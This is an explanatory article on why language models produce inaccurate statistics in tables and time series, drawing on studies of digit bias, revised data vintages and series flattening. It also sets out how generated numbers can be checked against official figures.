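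|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth is one reason for the pattern. A town that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to get from 10,000 people to 20,000, but only about five to get from 90,000 to 100,000. Its population therefore starts with a 1 for much longer than it starts with a 9.

*Benford's Curse* examined the digits in Olmo-mix-1124, a 22-terabyte collection of training text, and found a strong skew towards small digits that resembled Benford's law. The researchers gave six open models more than 7,000 problems in arithmetic, simple algebra and number sequences. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers, which means a model without a preference would use each digit about 10% of the time. For Mistral-7B, 1 often made up more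 than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were underrepresented.

The skew was stronger in wrong answers. The researchers recorded the first digit in each that differed from the correct answer, and for Mistral-7B these digits closely followed Benford's law. In a simpler error from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a sequence that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, but it took 1.81 as the last number. It correctly identified the last number in another sequence, which ended in 1.05.

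To test whether the preference causes errors, the researchers looked for neurons (individual units in the network) whose output favours the digit 1. They switched off the top 0.01% of these whenever the model was writing a digit. They tested four models on four types of problem, and the models wrote fewer 1s in every case. Between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

The intervention also changed many answers from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.05% of its answers to one set of algebra problems, but its accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so about 4.4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Across the 16 combinations of model and problem type, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.42 to +1.34 points and averaged +0.16. Almost any disturbance to a model would correct some answers and make others wrong. The paper's stronger evidence is that many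 of the corrected answers had originally contained a wrong small digit. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the training text caused the preference, because that would require changing the text and retraining a model.

These results may not carry over to tables of statistics. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether larger ones show the same preference for small first digits. The problems also tested arithmetic, where a model can work out the answer, rather than recall of published figures. In a real table, the preference might not be a mistake. Populations and company revenues often follow Benford's law, so a model that has to guess would do well to start with a 1 more often than a 9. The guess would still usually be wrong, but it would look more like a real figure.

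### Knowledge that the written figure doesn't express

A model's guess doesn't necessarily use everything the model has learned. Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England tested this with statistics on regions in the US, the UK, Germany and the rest of the EU, and on US listed companies. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number it wrote. They also recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each unfinished sentence. The hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers that the model computes before choosing its next token.

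They then fitted a linear model to estimate the true statistic from the hidden state. For US counties, they fitted it on some states and tested it on others, so it couldn't just copy values from neighbouring counties in the same state. The scores below are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the estimates put the counties or companies in exactly the right order, and 0 means their order is unrelated to the true one.

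| Statistic | Written figure | Estimate from hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio, US companies | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US companies | 0.39 | 0.28 |

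The hidden state gave better estimates than the written figures for most statistics, and the advantage was largest for obscure ones. For common statistics such as population, the written figures were about as good or better. The gap averaged about 16 percentage points for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

A rank correlation is high when estimates are in the right order, even if every one is wrong, so the paper's subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", doesn't mean that the model had memorised the right figures. The estimates from the hidden state didn't reproduce exact values, whereas the written answers gave the exact population of many counties. Filling a table from the hidden state would therefore produce better rough estimates but might not produce more correct cells.

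Some of the knowledge could also have come from the linear model, which learned from true statistics. For example, the hidden state may reflect how poor a county is, and the linear model may have learned from the data that poorer counties have more overdue mortgages. Buckmann and colleagues partly address this with a version that never saw a true value of the statistic it was estimating. They trained it on other statistics and on the language model's own written answers, and it still beat those answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. So the hidden state seems to contain useful information that the written figure leaves out.

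Apart from population, the model's figures for the county statistics that the researchers plotted clustered on a few values. Most states had several of these values, so the model wasn't simply writing state averages. It seems to write a typical figure for that kind of place, which would make a column look reasonable but lose most of the real differences between its rows. The same tendency could smooth a time series.

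Reasoning at length doesn't reliably fix this. The researchers gave the same task to QwQ-32B, a model that works through a problem before answering. Asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it recalled a national rate of about 1.8%, supposed that New Jersey's was a bit higher, and then considered whether the county's was higher still. That is a sensible way to make an estimate, but in a table the result would look like a published statistic. QwQ-32B did much better than the model it was built from on the three county statistics where that model was worst, but it wasn't consistently better overall. It used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for the original model.

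Buckmann and colleagues asked for one figure at a time, so a table can't have caused the gap they found. The Maricopa County error in RelationalFactQA is a different problem, and none of the three explanations fully accounts for it. The pressure to fill a cell explains why a model guesses when it lacks a figure, but not why it gets a figure wrong when it can recall the right one. A preference for small digits only weakly explains why the model gave 8,500 instead of 9,224. The wrong figure looks like a round estimate, so the model may have used a typical value partway through a long table, but no known experiment has tested this.

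## What goes wrong when a model writes out a time series?

A time series gives one quantity at successive dates, such as the unemployment rate by month. People usually read one to see whether the quantity rose or fell, so a model can get every figure nearly right and still mislead them about the direction. The most detailed evidence comes from researchers at the US Federal Reserve, who found that a model working from memory reproduced some economic series closely but missed many short-run swings in others. Judging by its errors, the model seems to have mixed the first published value of a statistic with later revisions, and possibly one quarter's value with the next.

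### Four US series from memory

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed-book on quarterly figures for unemployment, consumer price inflation, real GDP growth and industrial production growth. They asked for one quarter at a time and told the model to reason step by step and give one number even if it was unsure. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

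The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, a measure that counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Decade | Unemployment | Consumer prices | GDP | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment and inflation figures for 1990 to 2019 were close to the official ones. Its GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarterly swings, and its industrial production figures missed almost all of those swings.

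Part of this contrast comes from how the series are defined. Inflation here is the change over four quarters, which moves slowly. GDP and industrial production are quarterly changes expressed at an annual rate, which multiplies any error in a quarter's growth by about four. The larger errors in early decades may reflect a more volatile economy rather than weaker recall by the model. Crane and colleagues point out that this volatility would also have increased the errors of a model that always wrote something like a moving average.

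The researchers assembled each series from separate answers instead of having the model write it out whole, so the study measures what a model could draw on when filling a table, not how the table affects the model's answers. A single answer would have been less accurate than the averages. The ten GDP figures for a quarter had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and setting the model's randomness to zero hardly reduced it.

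Smaller open models show a similar pattern. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven of them only a date and asked whether US GDP growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured how often each model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which would be 50% by guessing. The models scored 70% to 82% when the quarters came from different years, but only 53% to 62% when they came from the same year. Few years contained both strong and weak quarters, so the same-year scores don't settle whether the models remembered individual quarters.

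The most recent figures in a series need particular care. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended in April 2024, and its errors roughly doubled over the year before that date in most of the four series. The researchers suggest this was because less had been written about those months by then. The model also gave figures for every quarter up to early 2027, which followed a fairly smooth trend. Its full answers made clear that these were forecasts, but someone who copied only the numbers into a table would lose that warning.

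A model's memory can end well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated US financial facts. GPT-5's accuracy held up until its stated cutoff of September 2024, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff.

### First published and revised figures

Statistics offices revise their figures as more data come in, and economists call the version published on a given date a vintage. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that 99.1% of the US real GDP figures in its sample had changed at least once since publication, compared with 58.2% of unemployment rates. GDP growth for a past quarter therefore usually has several official values.

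Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the fully revised GDP figures and, separately, for the first published ones. They then tested how well the two official series together explained the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. If the model had kept the vintages apart, the series it wasn't asked for should have added nothing. It improved the fit in both cases. When the researchers forced the two weights to add up to one, they got:

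| The model was asked for | Weight on first published | Weight on fully revised |
|---|---|---|
| Fully revised growth | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| First published growth | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Suppose the office first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. With these weights, the model would give 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first one. Neither number was published, so both would count as fabricated under the definition used here, even though the model may have learned two genuine figures.

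However, the weights describe averages across answers. A model that gave the first figure in 40% of answers and the revised figure in the rest would produce similar weights without blending the two in any single answer. A table made in one pass would then contain real figures from different vintages, which is a different error from blending and easier to trace.

For recent years, the model seems more accurate when asked for the first published figure. Its error for the 2010s was 0.55 points on first published growth and 1.07 on revised growth, perhaps because news coverage concentrates on the first release. But for the 1980s and 1990s, it did slightly better on the revised figures.

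Asking a model for the figures that were available on a particular day is also risky. Crane and colleagues took 13 monthly US indicators and asked a model, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which month's figure was the latest available. The model was usually close, but on 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator gave a month whose figure hadn't been published yet.

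### Neighbouring quarters

A model could also flatten a series by letting the figures on either side of a quarter influence the one it writes. Crane and colleagues looked for this by testing whether unexpected news about the next quarter affected the model's figure for the current one. They told the model to give first published GDP growth without using data for later quarters, and calculated two quantities:

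error = actual growth this quarter − the model's figure

surprise = actual growth next quarter − the growth that forecasters had expected

The expectations came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of US economists. If the model used no information from the future, its error should be unrelated to the surprise, which is the difference between the actual value and the expected one.

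Compared directly, the two were unrelated. A relationship appeared once the researchers accounted for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for the growth that forecasters expected next. For 1990 to 2024, leaving out 2020, their fitted equation can be rearranged to give the model's figure:

model's figure ≈ 0.49 × this quarter + 0.15 × last quarter + 0.01 × the quarter before that + 0.58 × expected growth next quarter + 0.16 × surprise next quarter − 0.20

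The first weight shows how much the model flattened the series. When growth in one quarter was a point higher and everything else was the same, the model's figure was only about half a point higher. The weight on the surprise is evidence that later data leaked in, because the surprise is the part of next quarter's growth that nobody could have known at the time.

Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and the cause of the flattening is much less well established than the flattening itself. The relationship is statistically clear for 1960 to 1989 and for 1990 to 2024 without 2020, but not for the whole period with 2020 included. The survey may not capture everything a good forecaster could have known. Mixed vintages could also explain some of the relationship, if quarters that were later revised upwards tended to come before unexpectedly strong ones.

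### Higher recall in GPT-4o

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found much more accurate recall in *The Memorization Problem*. They asked GPT-4o, also closed-book, for US economic figures from January 1990 onwards. For GDP and inflation, they asked for the earliest estimate and scored the answer against the first vintage. The table compares results for dates before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends. Errors are averages in percentage points, ignoring sign.

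| Series | Error before cutoff | Direction of change correct before cutoff | Error after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 97% | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 93% | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 83% | 0.26 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 88% | 0.48 |

The results after the cutoff cover only six quarters of GDP and 17 months of the other series, but accuracy drops enough to suggest that the model recalled the earlier figures rather than estimating them.

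For first published GDP growth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's root mean squared error was 1.36 points in the 1990s, 1.09 in the 2000s and 0.55 in the 2010s. A root mean squared error can't be smaller than the simple average error, which the table uses, so the real gap is narrower than it looks. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model or the prompt accounts for the difference. No known study has run both prompts on both models, so it isn't clear which matters more. Other models may not flatten GDP figures as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

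Even small errors in a time series can make the direction of change wrong. When GPT-4o wrote out the unemployment rate, its average error was only 0.03 percentage points, but it got the direction of change wrong about one month in six. The official rate is rounded to a tenth of a point and often moves by a tenth or not at all, so an error of a tenth can turn a rise into no change. GPT-4o had the same problem with stock indices. Its daily closing values for the Nasdaq Composite were off by 1.8% on average, and it got the direction of the daily change right only 69% of the time.

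Recall also depended heavily on the period. The average error for monthly changes in US payroll employment was 66% over the whole period since 1990, but 0.00% for the last nine years before the cutoff. Checking a few recent months would not have revealed the errors in the 1990s data.

Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5 more recently, but with multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing a number. It chose the right answer for 76% of questions about monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. For the figures and prices, this score excludes questions that could be answered correctly by repeating the previous month's value, which made up 47% of the numerical questions.

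### UK growth in 1973

Many chatbots can now search the web, but search doesn't guarantee the right series. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) tested several chatbots and search tools in June 2025 by asking them for the quarterly percentage change in UK GDP in 1973. The first row shows the values from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the others are a selection of the answers.

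| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |

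ChatGPT refused to answer on a second attempt, and Perplexity gave different figures every time. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. A version of Meta's Llama without web access gave four different answers in four runs. Its figures for growth in the last quarter ranged from −0.9% to 3.6%. Users can treat variation like this as a warning that a model's figures are guesses.

Some of the wrong answers are worse than others. ChatGPT's figures and Copilot's first set are close to the correct ones and still show the economy starting to shrink in the third quarter. DeepSeek put the start of the decline one quarter late. Perplexity's figures showed the economy growing all year, so a reader would have missed the downturn.

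In at least one cell, Google's summary seems to have reported growth over a year instead of growth over a quarter. Compounding the four official rates gives growth of about 3.7% over the year to the fourth quarter, which matches one of the summary's two answers for that quarter. Google's figures were therefore probably not invented. The right page was the first result in Google's search.

The near misses may also have an innocent explanation. The Market Research Society test turned up two ONS pages with different numbers, apparently because the ONS had revised the figures for the first two quarters between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT's only errors were in those two quarters. The test didn't check ChatGPT's answers against older versions of the data, so it can't show whether they were out of date or made up. It also put only one question to systems that have since changed, so its results are useful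 as examples but not as an estimate of how often chatbots get such figures wrong.

### Measuring errors in a series

The usual summary scores can miss the kind of flattening that Crane and colleagues found. Suppose a model writes out electricity generation in Arden, the invented country from the first section, in terawatt-hours. For every year except the first and last, it gives the average of the true values for that year, the year before and the year after.

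| Year | Official | Model | Official change | Model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34.0 | 34.0 | | |
| 2017 | 35.8 | 35.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 2018 | 37.6 | 37.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| 2019 | 39.7 | 38.4 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| 2020 | 37.9 | 39.0 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| 2021 | 39.4 | 39.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2022 | 41.2 | 41.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| 2023 | 43.0 | 43.0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

Generation fell in 2020, but the model's series shows it rising every year. A check with a 5% tolerance would miss this error, because no figure is off by more than 3.3%. The model's series and the real one also have exactly the same average, 38.6, and a correlation of 0.97.

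Errors in levels hardly register this. They average 0.33 terawatt-hours, or less than 1% of the typical value. The average error in the yearly changes is 0.71, which is 40% of the average change of 1.8. Errors in changes follow directly from errors in levels:

error in the change = error in this year's level − error in last year's level

The model's figure is 1.3 too low in 2019 and 1.1 too high in 2020, so the change from 2019 to 2020 is 2.4 too high. If every figure had been 1.3 too low, all the changes would have been correct. Levels and changes need separate scores because a series can score well on one and badly on the other.

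Even a score for direction makes the model look better than it should, since it gets the direction of six of the seven changes right. Turning points are a stricter test. The official series has a peak in 2019 and a low point in 2020, and the model's series has neither. A full score would also count any turning points the model adds that are not in the official series.

These measures need a simple baseline for comparison, such as repeating the last known value. That baseline can be right surprisingly often when a series moves slowly, as with Qian and colleagues' 47%. But it never finds a turning point on time, which is another reason to score turning points separately.

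Finally, each measure should be calculated against every relevant vintage. Suppose Arden's statistics office first published 41.5 for 2022 and 42.6 for 2023, before revising them to 41.2 and 43.0. Generation rose by 1.1 in the first version and by 1.8 in the revised one. A model that took 2022 from the first version and 2023 from the revised one would show a rise of 1.5. Both of its figures would be genuine, but the rise wouldn't match either vintage. A score against only the latest figures would record one small error and miss the reason for it. (Choosing the right official series in the first place is a separate problem.)

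### When the model can look up the figure

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models every hour for nowcasts, which are estimates of economic indicators that haven't been published yet. The indicators were for the US, and the models had web search. The prompt didn't allow blanks, so a model had to give a number whether or not one existed.

One of GPT-5's explanations shows that a model can give a level that contradicts its own predicted change, even when it has looked up the starting point. It took a GDP of $24,066 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and expected growth at an annual rate of 1.3% in the second. It then added the full 1.3% to get $24,379 billion, although a single quarter at that rate would give only about $24,144 billion. Citing mixed signals, it chose to "shave modestly" and gave a final figure of $24,050 billion,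 which is below the starting figure and therefore implies a decline instead of the growth it expected.

The results were much better once an official figure existed. GPT-5 was kept running for five days after three official data releases in April 2026. Within a day, its unemployment estimates moved from 4.40–4.45% to the published 4.3%, and its GDP growth estimates moved from 2.1–2.3% to the published 2.0%. Its inflation estimates settled on the published 3.3%. All three stayed close to the official values for the rest of the five days.

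This is good evidence that a model with search can reliably report a new official figure, but the three indicators are among the most widely reported in the world. GPT-5 also needed only the latest value of each, not a long history with several vintages. Its prompt specified the unit, the period and the type of growth rate, whereas the question about UK growth in 1973 did not specify the kind of percentage change.

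## How are generated numbers checked against official statistics?

Checking a generated number means comparing it with the published figure it should equal. The comparison is simple, but choosing the right figure is often hard because official bodies publish several versions of the same quantity, and a correct number can look wrong when compared with the wrong version. In such tests, chatbots have often gotten official figures slightly wrong. Models do better when they write a program to fetch the data, but the program can run without any visible error and still return a wrong answer.

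### The procedure

A full check has six steps:

1. Write down exactly which figure each cell should contain, including the concept, unit, seasonal adjustment, place, period and vintage.
2. Retrieve the reference series from the organisation that publishes it, and save a dated copy.
3. Match the rows and columns of the generated table to the reference.
4. Convert both sets of figures to the same unit.
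5. Choose a tolerance before looking at the results.
6. Score the cells that the model filled separately from those it left blank.

Step 1 usually takes the most thought. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), considers a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. It lists 20 places to look, from national statistics offices to commercial databases, and 11 measures that might fit. An AI system may choose a source and measure without telling the user. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* gives the example of a system that treats "inflation" as whichever indicator is easiest to find.

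| What to fix | Two official figures that can both be right |
|---|---|
| Concept | Growth in GDP with and without the effect of inflation |
| Unit | Output in euros and in dollars |
| Seasonal adjustment | Unemployment with and without its usual seasonal swings |
| Place | A figure for England and one for the whole UK |
| Period | Average inflation over a year and inflation in December |
| Vintage | The first published figure and the revised one |

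The vintage of the official figures can matter more than all the other factors. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) reports that Nigeria waited 20 years to update the base year of its national accounts, and that the update increased the measured size of its economy by almost 60%. A model that had learned the old figure would appear badly wrong when checked against the new one.

In step 2, the reference should come from the original publisher because a web search can return copies of an invented number. Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026) is an experimenter's account of putting 50,000 invented statistics online to see how AI search engines would treat them. Seven months later, they had appeared in ChatGPT's answers, a bank's research note and an academic article. Finding the same number in all three would not have been evidence that it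 was correct, because every copy would have come from the experiment.

Row labels can fail to match in step 3 when the model and the publisher use different names for a country, so matching on standard country codes is safer. Dates can also differ, since a financial year may start in April or July.

Step 6 also requires checking whether an official figure exists, because the reference can have blanks too, for instance when a country hasn't published its latest data.

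| | Official figure exists | No official figure exists |
|---|---|---|
| Model fills the cell | Compare the two figures | Probably fabricated, unless the model labels it as an estimate or shows a valid calculation |
| Model leaves the cell blank | Missing value, which lowers coverage | Correct |

Cells without an official figure are a useful test of fabrication. A wrong number elsewhere in the table might come from another vintage of the data or a related series, but a number in one of these cells has far fewer explanations other than fabrication. A benchmark loses this evidence if it drops these cells because they have no reference value.

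### Two correct growth rates for the same year

Here is Arden's GDP after inflation, in billions of its invented currency:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100.0 | 101.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 406.0 |
| 2024 | 103.5 | 103.6 | 103.5 | 103.4 | 414.0 |

The statistics office compares the totals for 2023 and 2024 and reports growth of 2.0% in 2024. The central bank compares the last quarter of 2024 with the last quarter of 2023 and reports 0.4%. Both calculations are correct and use the same data. They differ because most of the growth took place during 2023, which raised the 2024 total even though the economy had almost stopped growing by then.

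Suppose a user asks for growth between yearly totals, and the model's table gives 0.4% where the checker's reference is 2.0%. The cell is wrong, but the model may not have fabricated the number. The checker can find out by comparing 0.4% with other official figures for the same quantity.

The more official figures a checker tries, the more likely a generated number is to match one by chance. Growth rates between 0.0% and 3.0%, rounded to one decimal place, have only 31 possible values, so a number picked at random from that range has a 19% chance of matching one of six different official figures. It is therefore better to list the acceptable figures in advance than to keep trying new ones until one matches.

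One mismatch in Tebrake's slides remains unexplained. A chatbot gave a debt figure of 117.1, which matches neither the gross debt (123.256) nor the net debt (97.594) in the October 2024 issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main set of economic figures and forecasts. The chatbot's figure might have come from another issue or another publisher, or it might have been made up. It is just within 5% of the gross figure, so a check with a 5% tolerance would have missed the mismatch.

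### The IMF's test of a G7 table

*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots often give "reasonable" but incorrect official figures. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the researchers asked for a CSV file (a plain-text table) of economic growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same prompt 25 times in three settings.

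| Setting | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| All in the same conversation, with the *World Economic Outlook* loaded | 5 | 14% |

The blog attributes these results to "ChatGPT" without giving a version or explaining what counted as a correct response. If the researchers scored every prompt, the percentages can't be shares of whole tables, because ten tables could only give multiples of 10% and five tables multiples of 20%.

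A complete table has 56 cells. The results fit a count of correct cells (about 190 of 560, 95 of 560 and 39 of 280) and a count of correct country rows (24 of 70, 12 of 70 and 5 of 35) equally well. If the researchers counted cells, ChatGPT got about a third of its figures right in its best setting. If they counted rows in which every figure was right, and errors fell independently, it would have got about 87% of its figures right.

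The reported accuracy seems more likely to be per cell. Kroese, the IMF's chief statistician, described what appears to be the same test in December 2025 and wrote that "most of the numbers are close but incorrect". That fits a per-cell accuracy of 14% to 34% much better than one of 87%. If it was the same test, the model dates from 2025 or earlier.

The differences between the settings are less informative than they look, because ChatGPT can copy its earlier tables when it answers the same prompt repeatedly in one conversation. The ten tables behind the 34% result may be little more than one table repeated, and so may the five behind the 14% result. The 17% result is probably the best single estimate, because its ten tables came from separate conversations, which is also closer to how most people would use the tool.

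The low score with the document loaded is still surprising, because the best models in the FAITH benchmark got about nine in ten missing numbers right when they had the company's tables. But FAITH supplied only the relevant tables and text, whereas the *World Economic Outlook* is a long report with many similar tables. ChatGPT may have read the wrong row or failed to extract the table properly. It may also have made a mistake in the first answer and repeated it in the other four.

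Some of the wrong figures may have been out of date. The IMF publishes a new *World Economic Outlook* twice a year, and each issue revises figures in the last one. If ChatGPT used an older issue, many of its growth rates would have been close but incorrect, as Kroese describes. Scoring the tables against earlier issues as well could have tested this.

The IMF's researchers suggest a series of prompts that directs the chatbot first to a particular dataset and then to its figures. For the longer term, they propose StatGPT, a system in which the model writes a database query and the database returns the number.

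### What tolerance does to near misses

A tolerance limits how far a generated number can be from the official one, whatever the reason for the difference. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that puts the Philippines' 2024 growth at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. The paper treats this as an error, but 5.7% rounds to 6%. A 10% tolerance would accept the model's figure and a 5% tolerance would reject it, whether or not the user wanted a whole number.

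*AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026) contains some real near misses. The researchers built 4,138 questions from 204 World Bank reports on African economies and tested GPT-5.5 and three other models on 826 of them. The models answered from memory, from the passage containing the answer, or from five passages that a search had retrieved. Numerical answers within 1% of the reference counted as exact matches.

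The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, on questions that asked for a single fact, usually a number. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, so it isn't the share of correct figures.

| Model | From memory | With the right passage | With five retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.3 | 82.5 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 11.7 | 50.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 3.0 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
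| Gemma 4 12B | 3.2 | 45.2 | 70.5 |

All four models did badly from memory. All except GPT-5.5 scored higher with the retrieved passages than with the single, supposedly correct passage, probably because some of the single passages were too short. Ajayi and colleagues found that a model may reply "Information not provided" when the evidence leaves out some context.

They list three numerical near misses from answers based on retrieved passages:

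| Question | Reference | Answer | Source of the answer | Difference | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia's inflation, 2024 | 5.6% | 5.5% | An average instead of the December figure | 1.8% | No |
| Ghana's projected poverty rate, 2025 | 53.3% | 53.8% | A planning target | 0.9% | Yes |
| Malawi's GDP loss from climate change, 2050 | 15.8% | 15.7% | A different climate scenario | 0.6% | Yes |

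The 1% tolerance accepts the answers for Ghana and Malawi, which the paper presents as errors. It rejects the answer for Somalia, which is arguably acceptable because the question didn't specify December and the model stated that its figure was an average. A narrower tolerance would catch the two errors but would still reject the answer for Somalia. Fixing that requires a clearer question, which is why the procedure starts by defining the figure.

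Each of the three numbers came from a World Bank report, so none was fabricated, but each was the answer to a slightly different question. This is the same kind of error as the context mismatches that Cao and colleagues found in financial summaries.

Wider tolerances can change a result completely. Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, used statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They hid the number in statements about a country in a given year and asked Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, to supply it from memory. For a true value *v* and a tolerance *p*, they accepted any answer in the range:

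*v* ÷ (1 + *p*) to *v* × (1 + *p*)

This rule treats answers that are double the true value the same as answers that are half the true value. The table shows which answers the rule would accept if the true value were 40.

| Tolerance *p* | Accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 only | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 36.4 to 44 | 7.5% |
| 0.25 | 32 to 50 | 14.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.7 to 60 | 24.4% |
| 1 | 20 to 80 | 36.1% |
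| 2 | 13.3 to 120 | 47.1% |

The model's accuracy is 2% if an answer must be exact and 36% if it only has to be within a factor of two. The 36% figure shows that the model's answers were often roughly the right size. But calling that accuracy would be misleading for a table of statistics, because an unemployment rate of 8% would count as correct when the true rate is 4%.

Even some of the exact matches may have been luck. In a separate task, Devasier and colleagues showed the model the complete statements and asked whether they were true. The model supplied the exact number and accepted the statement in only 0.4% of cases. In another 1.6%, it supplied the exact number but called the statement false. However, it called 89% of all statements false, so doing so doesn't prove that it had guessed the number.

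Wrong figures can also be far from the truth. More than half of Qwen's answers were off by more than a factor of three. Kroese's near misses came from a table of growth rates for large, familiar economies, where almost any sensible guess is close to the right answer. If the true rate is 1.5% and a model picks at random from 0.0% to 3.0% in steps of a tenth, it has a 3% chance of an exact match and a 35% chance of coming within half a percentage point. Other statistics, such as the number of road accidents or tonnes of a crop, don't fall within such a narrow range.

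Percentage tolerances also work poorly for growth rates, because the allowed error shrinks to zero as the true value approaches zero. Tebrake's slides give 2024 growth of 2.8% for the US and 0.0% for Germany. With a tolerance of 10% of the true value, a model could write anything from 2.6% to 3.0% for the US, but only 0.0% for Germany. A fixed allowance in percentage points applies the same margin to both countries. For figures published to one decimal place, 0.05 points is a sensible choice because it accepts only differences that rounding can explain.

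A strict rule can also raise more false alarms. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that checks financial claims against documents. On 50 claims with invented values within 5% of the truth, it caught 71.4% of the errors. It mostly missed differences of up to 0.3 percentage points and money amounts off by up to 2%. Explicit numerical thresholds caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Nearly a third of the system's ordinary false alarms involved restated figures, where both the old and the new value were present.

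A checker can avoid much of this trade-off by reporting results at several tolerances, with separate columns for exact matches, differences that rounding explains and larger near misses. The checker then needs to compare the near misses with earlier vintages and neighbouring series before calling them fabricated.

### Errors by region

An overall score can also hide large differences between countries. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and GDP, for countries around the world. The models included GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all of which newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers calculated the error for each answer as:

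|model's figure − true figure| ÷ the larger of the two

For positive numbers, this error is 0 when the answer is exact and approaches 1 as the answer gets further from the true value. An answer of double or half the true value has an error of 0.5, which is the limit in Devasier and colleagues' rule when *p* is 1.

Errors in *WorldBench* were 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America, and also varied with national income. A likely explanation is that the training text contains less about poorer countries. Models' low scores on *AfriEconQA* when answering from memory are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because the benchmark covers only Africa. *TiEBe* (2025) also found gaps between regions and languages in models' recall of world events.

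Revisions may account for part of the gap in *WorldBench*. A model that perfectly recalled Nigeria's GDP from before the change of base year would have an error of about 0.37 against the new figure. If poorer countries tend to have larger revisions, outdated training data would worsen their scores more. Comparing the models' answers with older World Bank data could separate this effect from poor recall.

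Checks are more informative when they report accuracy by country or region as well as overall, because a model that does well on the G7 may do badly on a table that includes Chad or Malawi.

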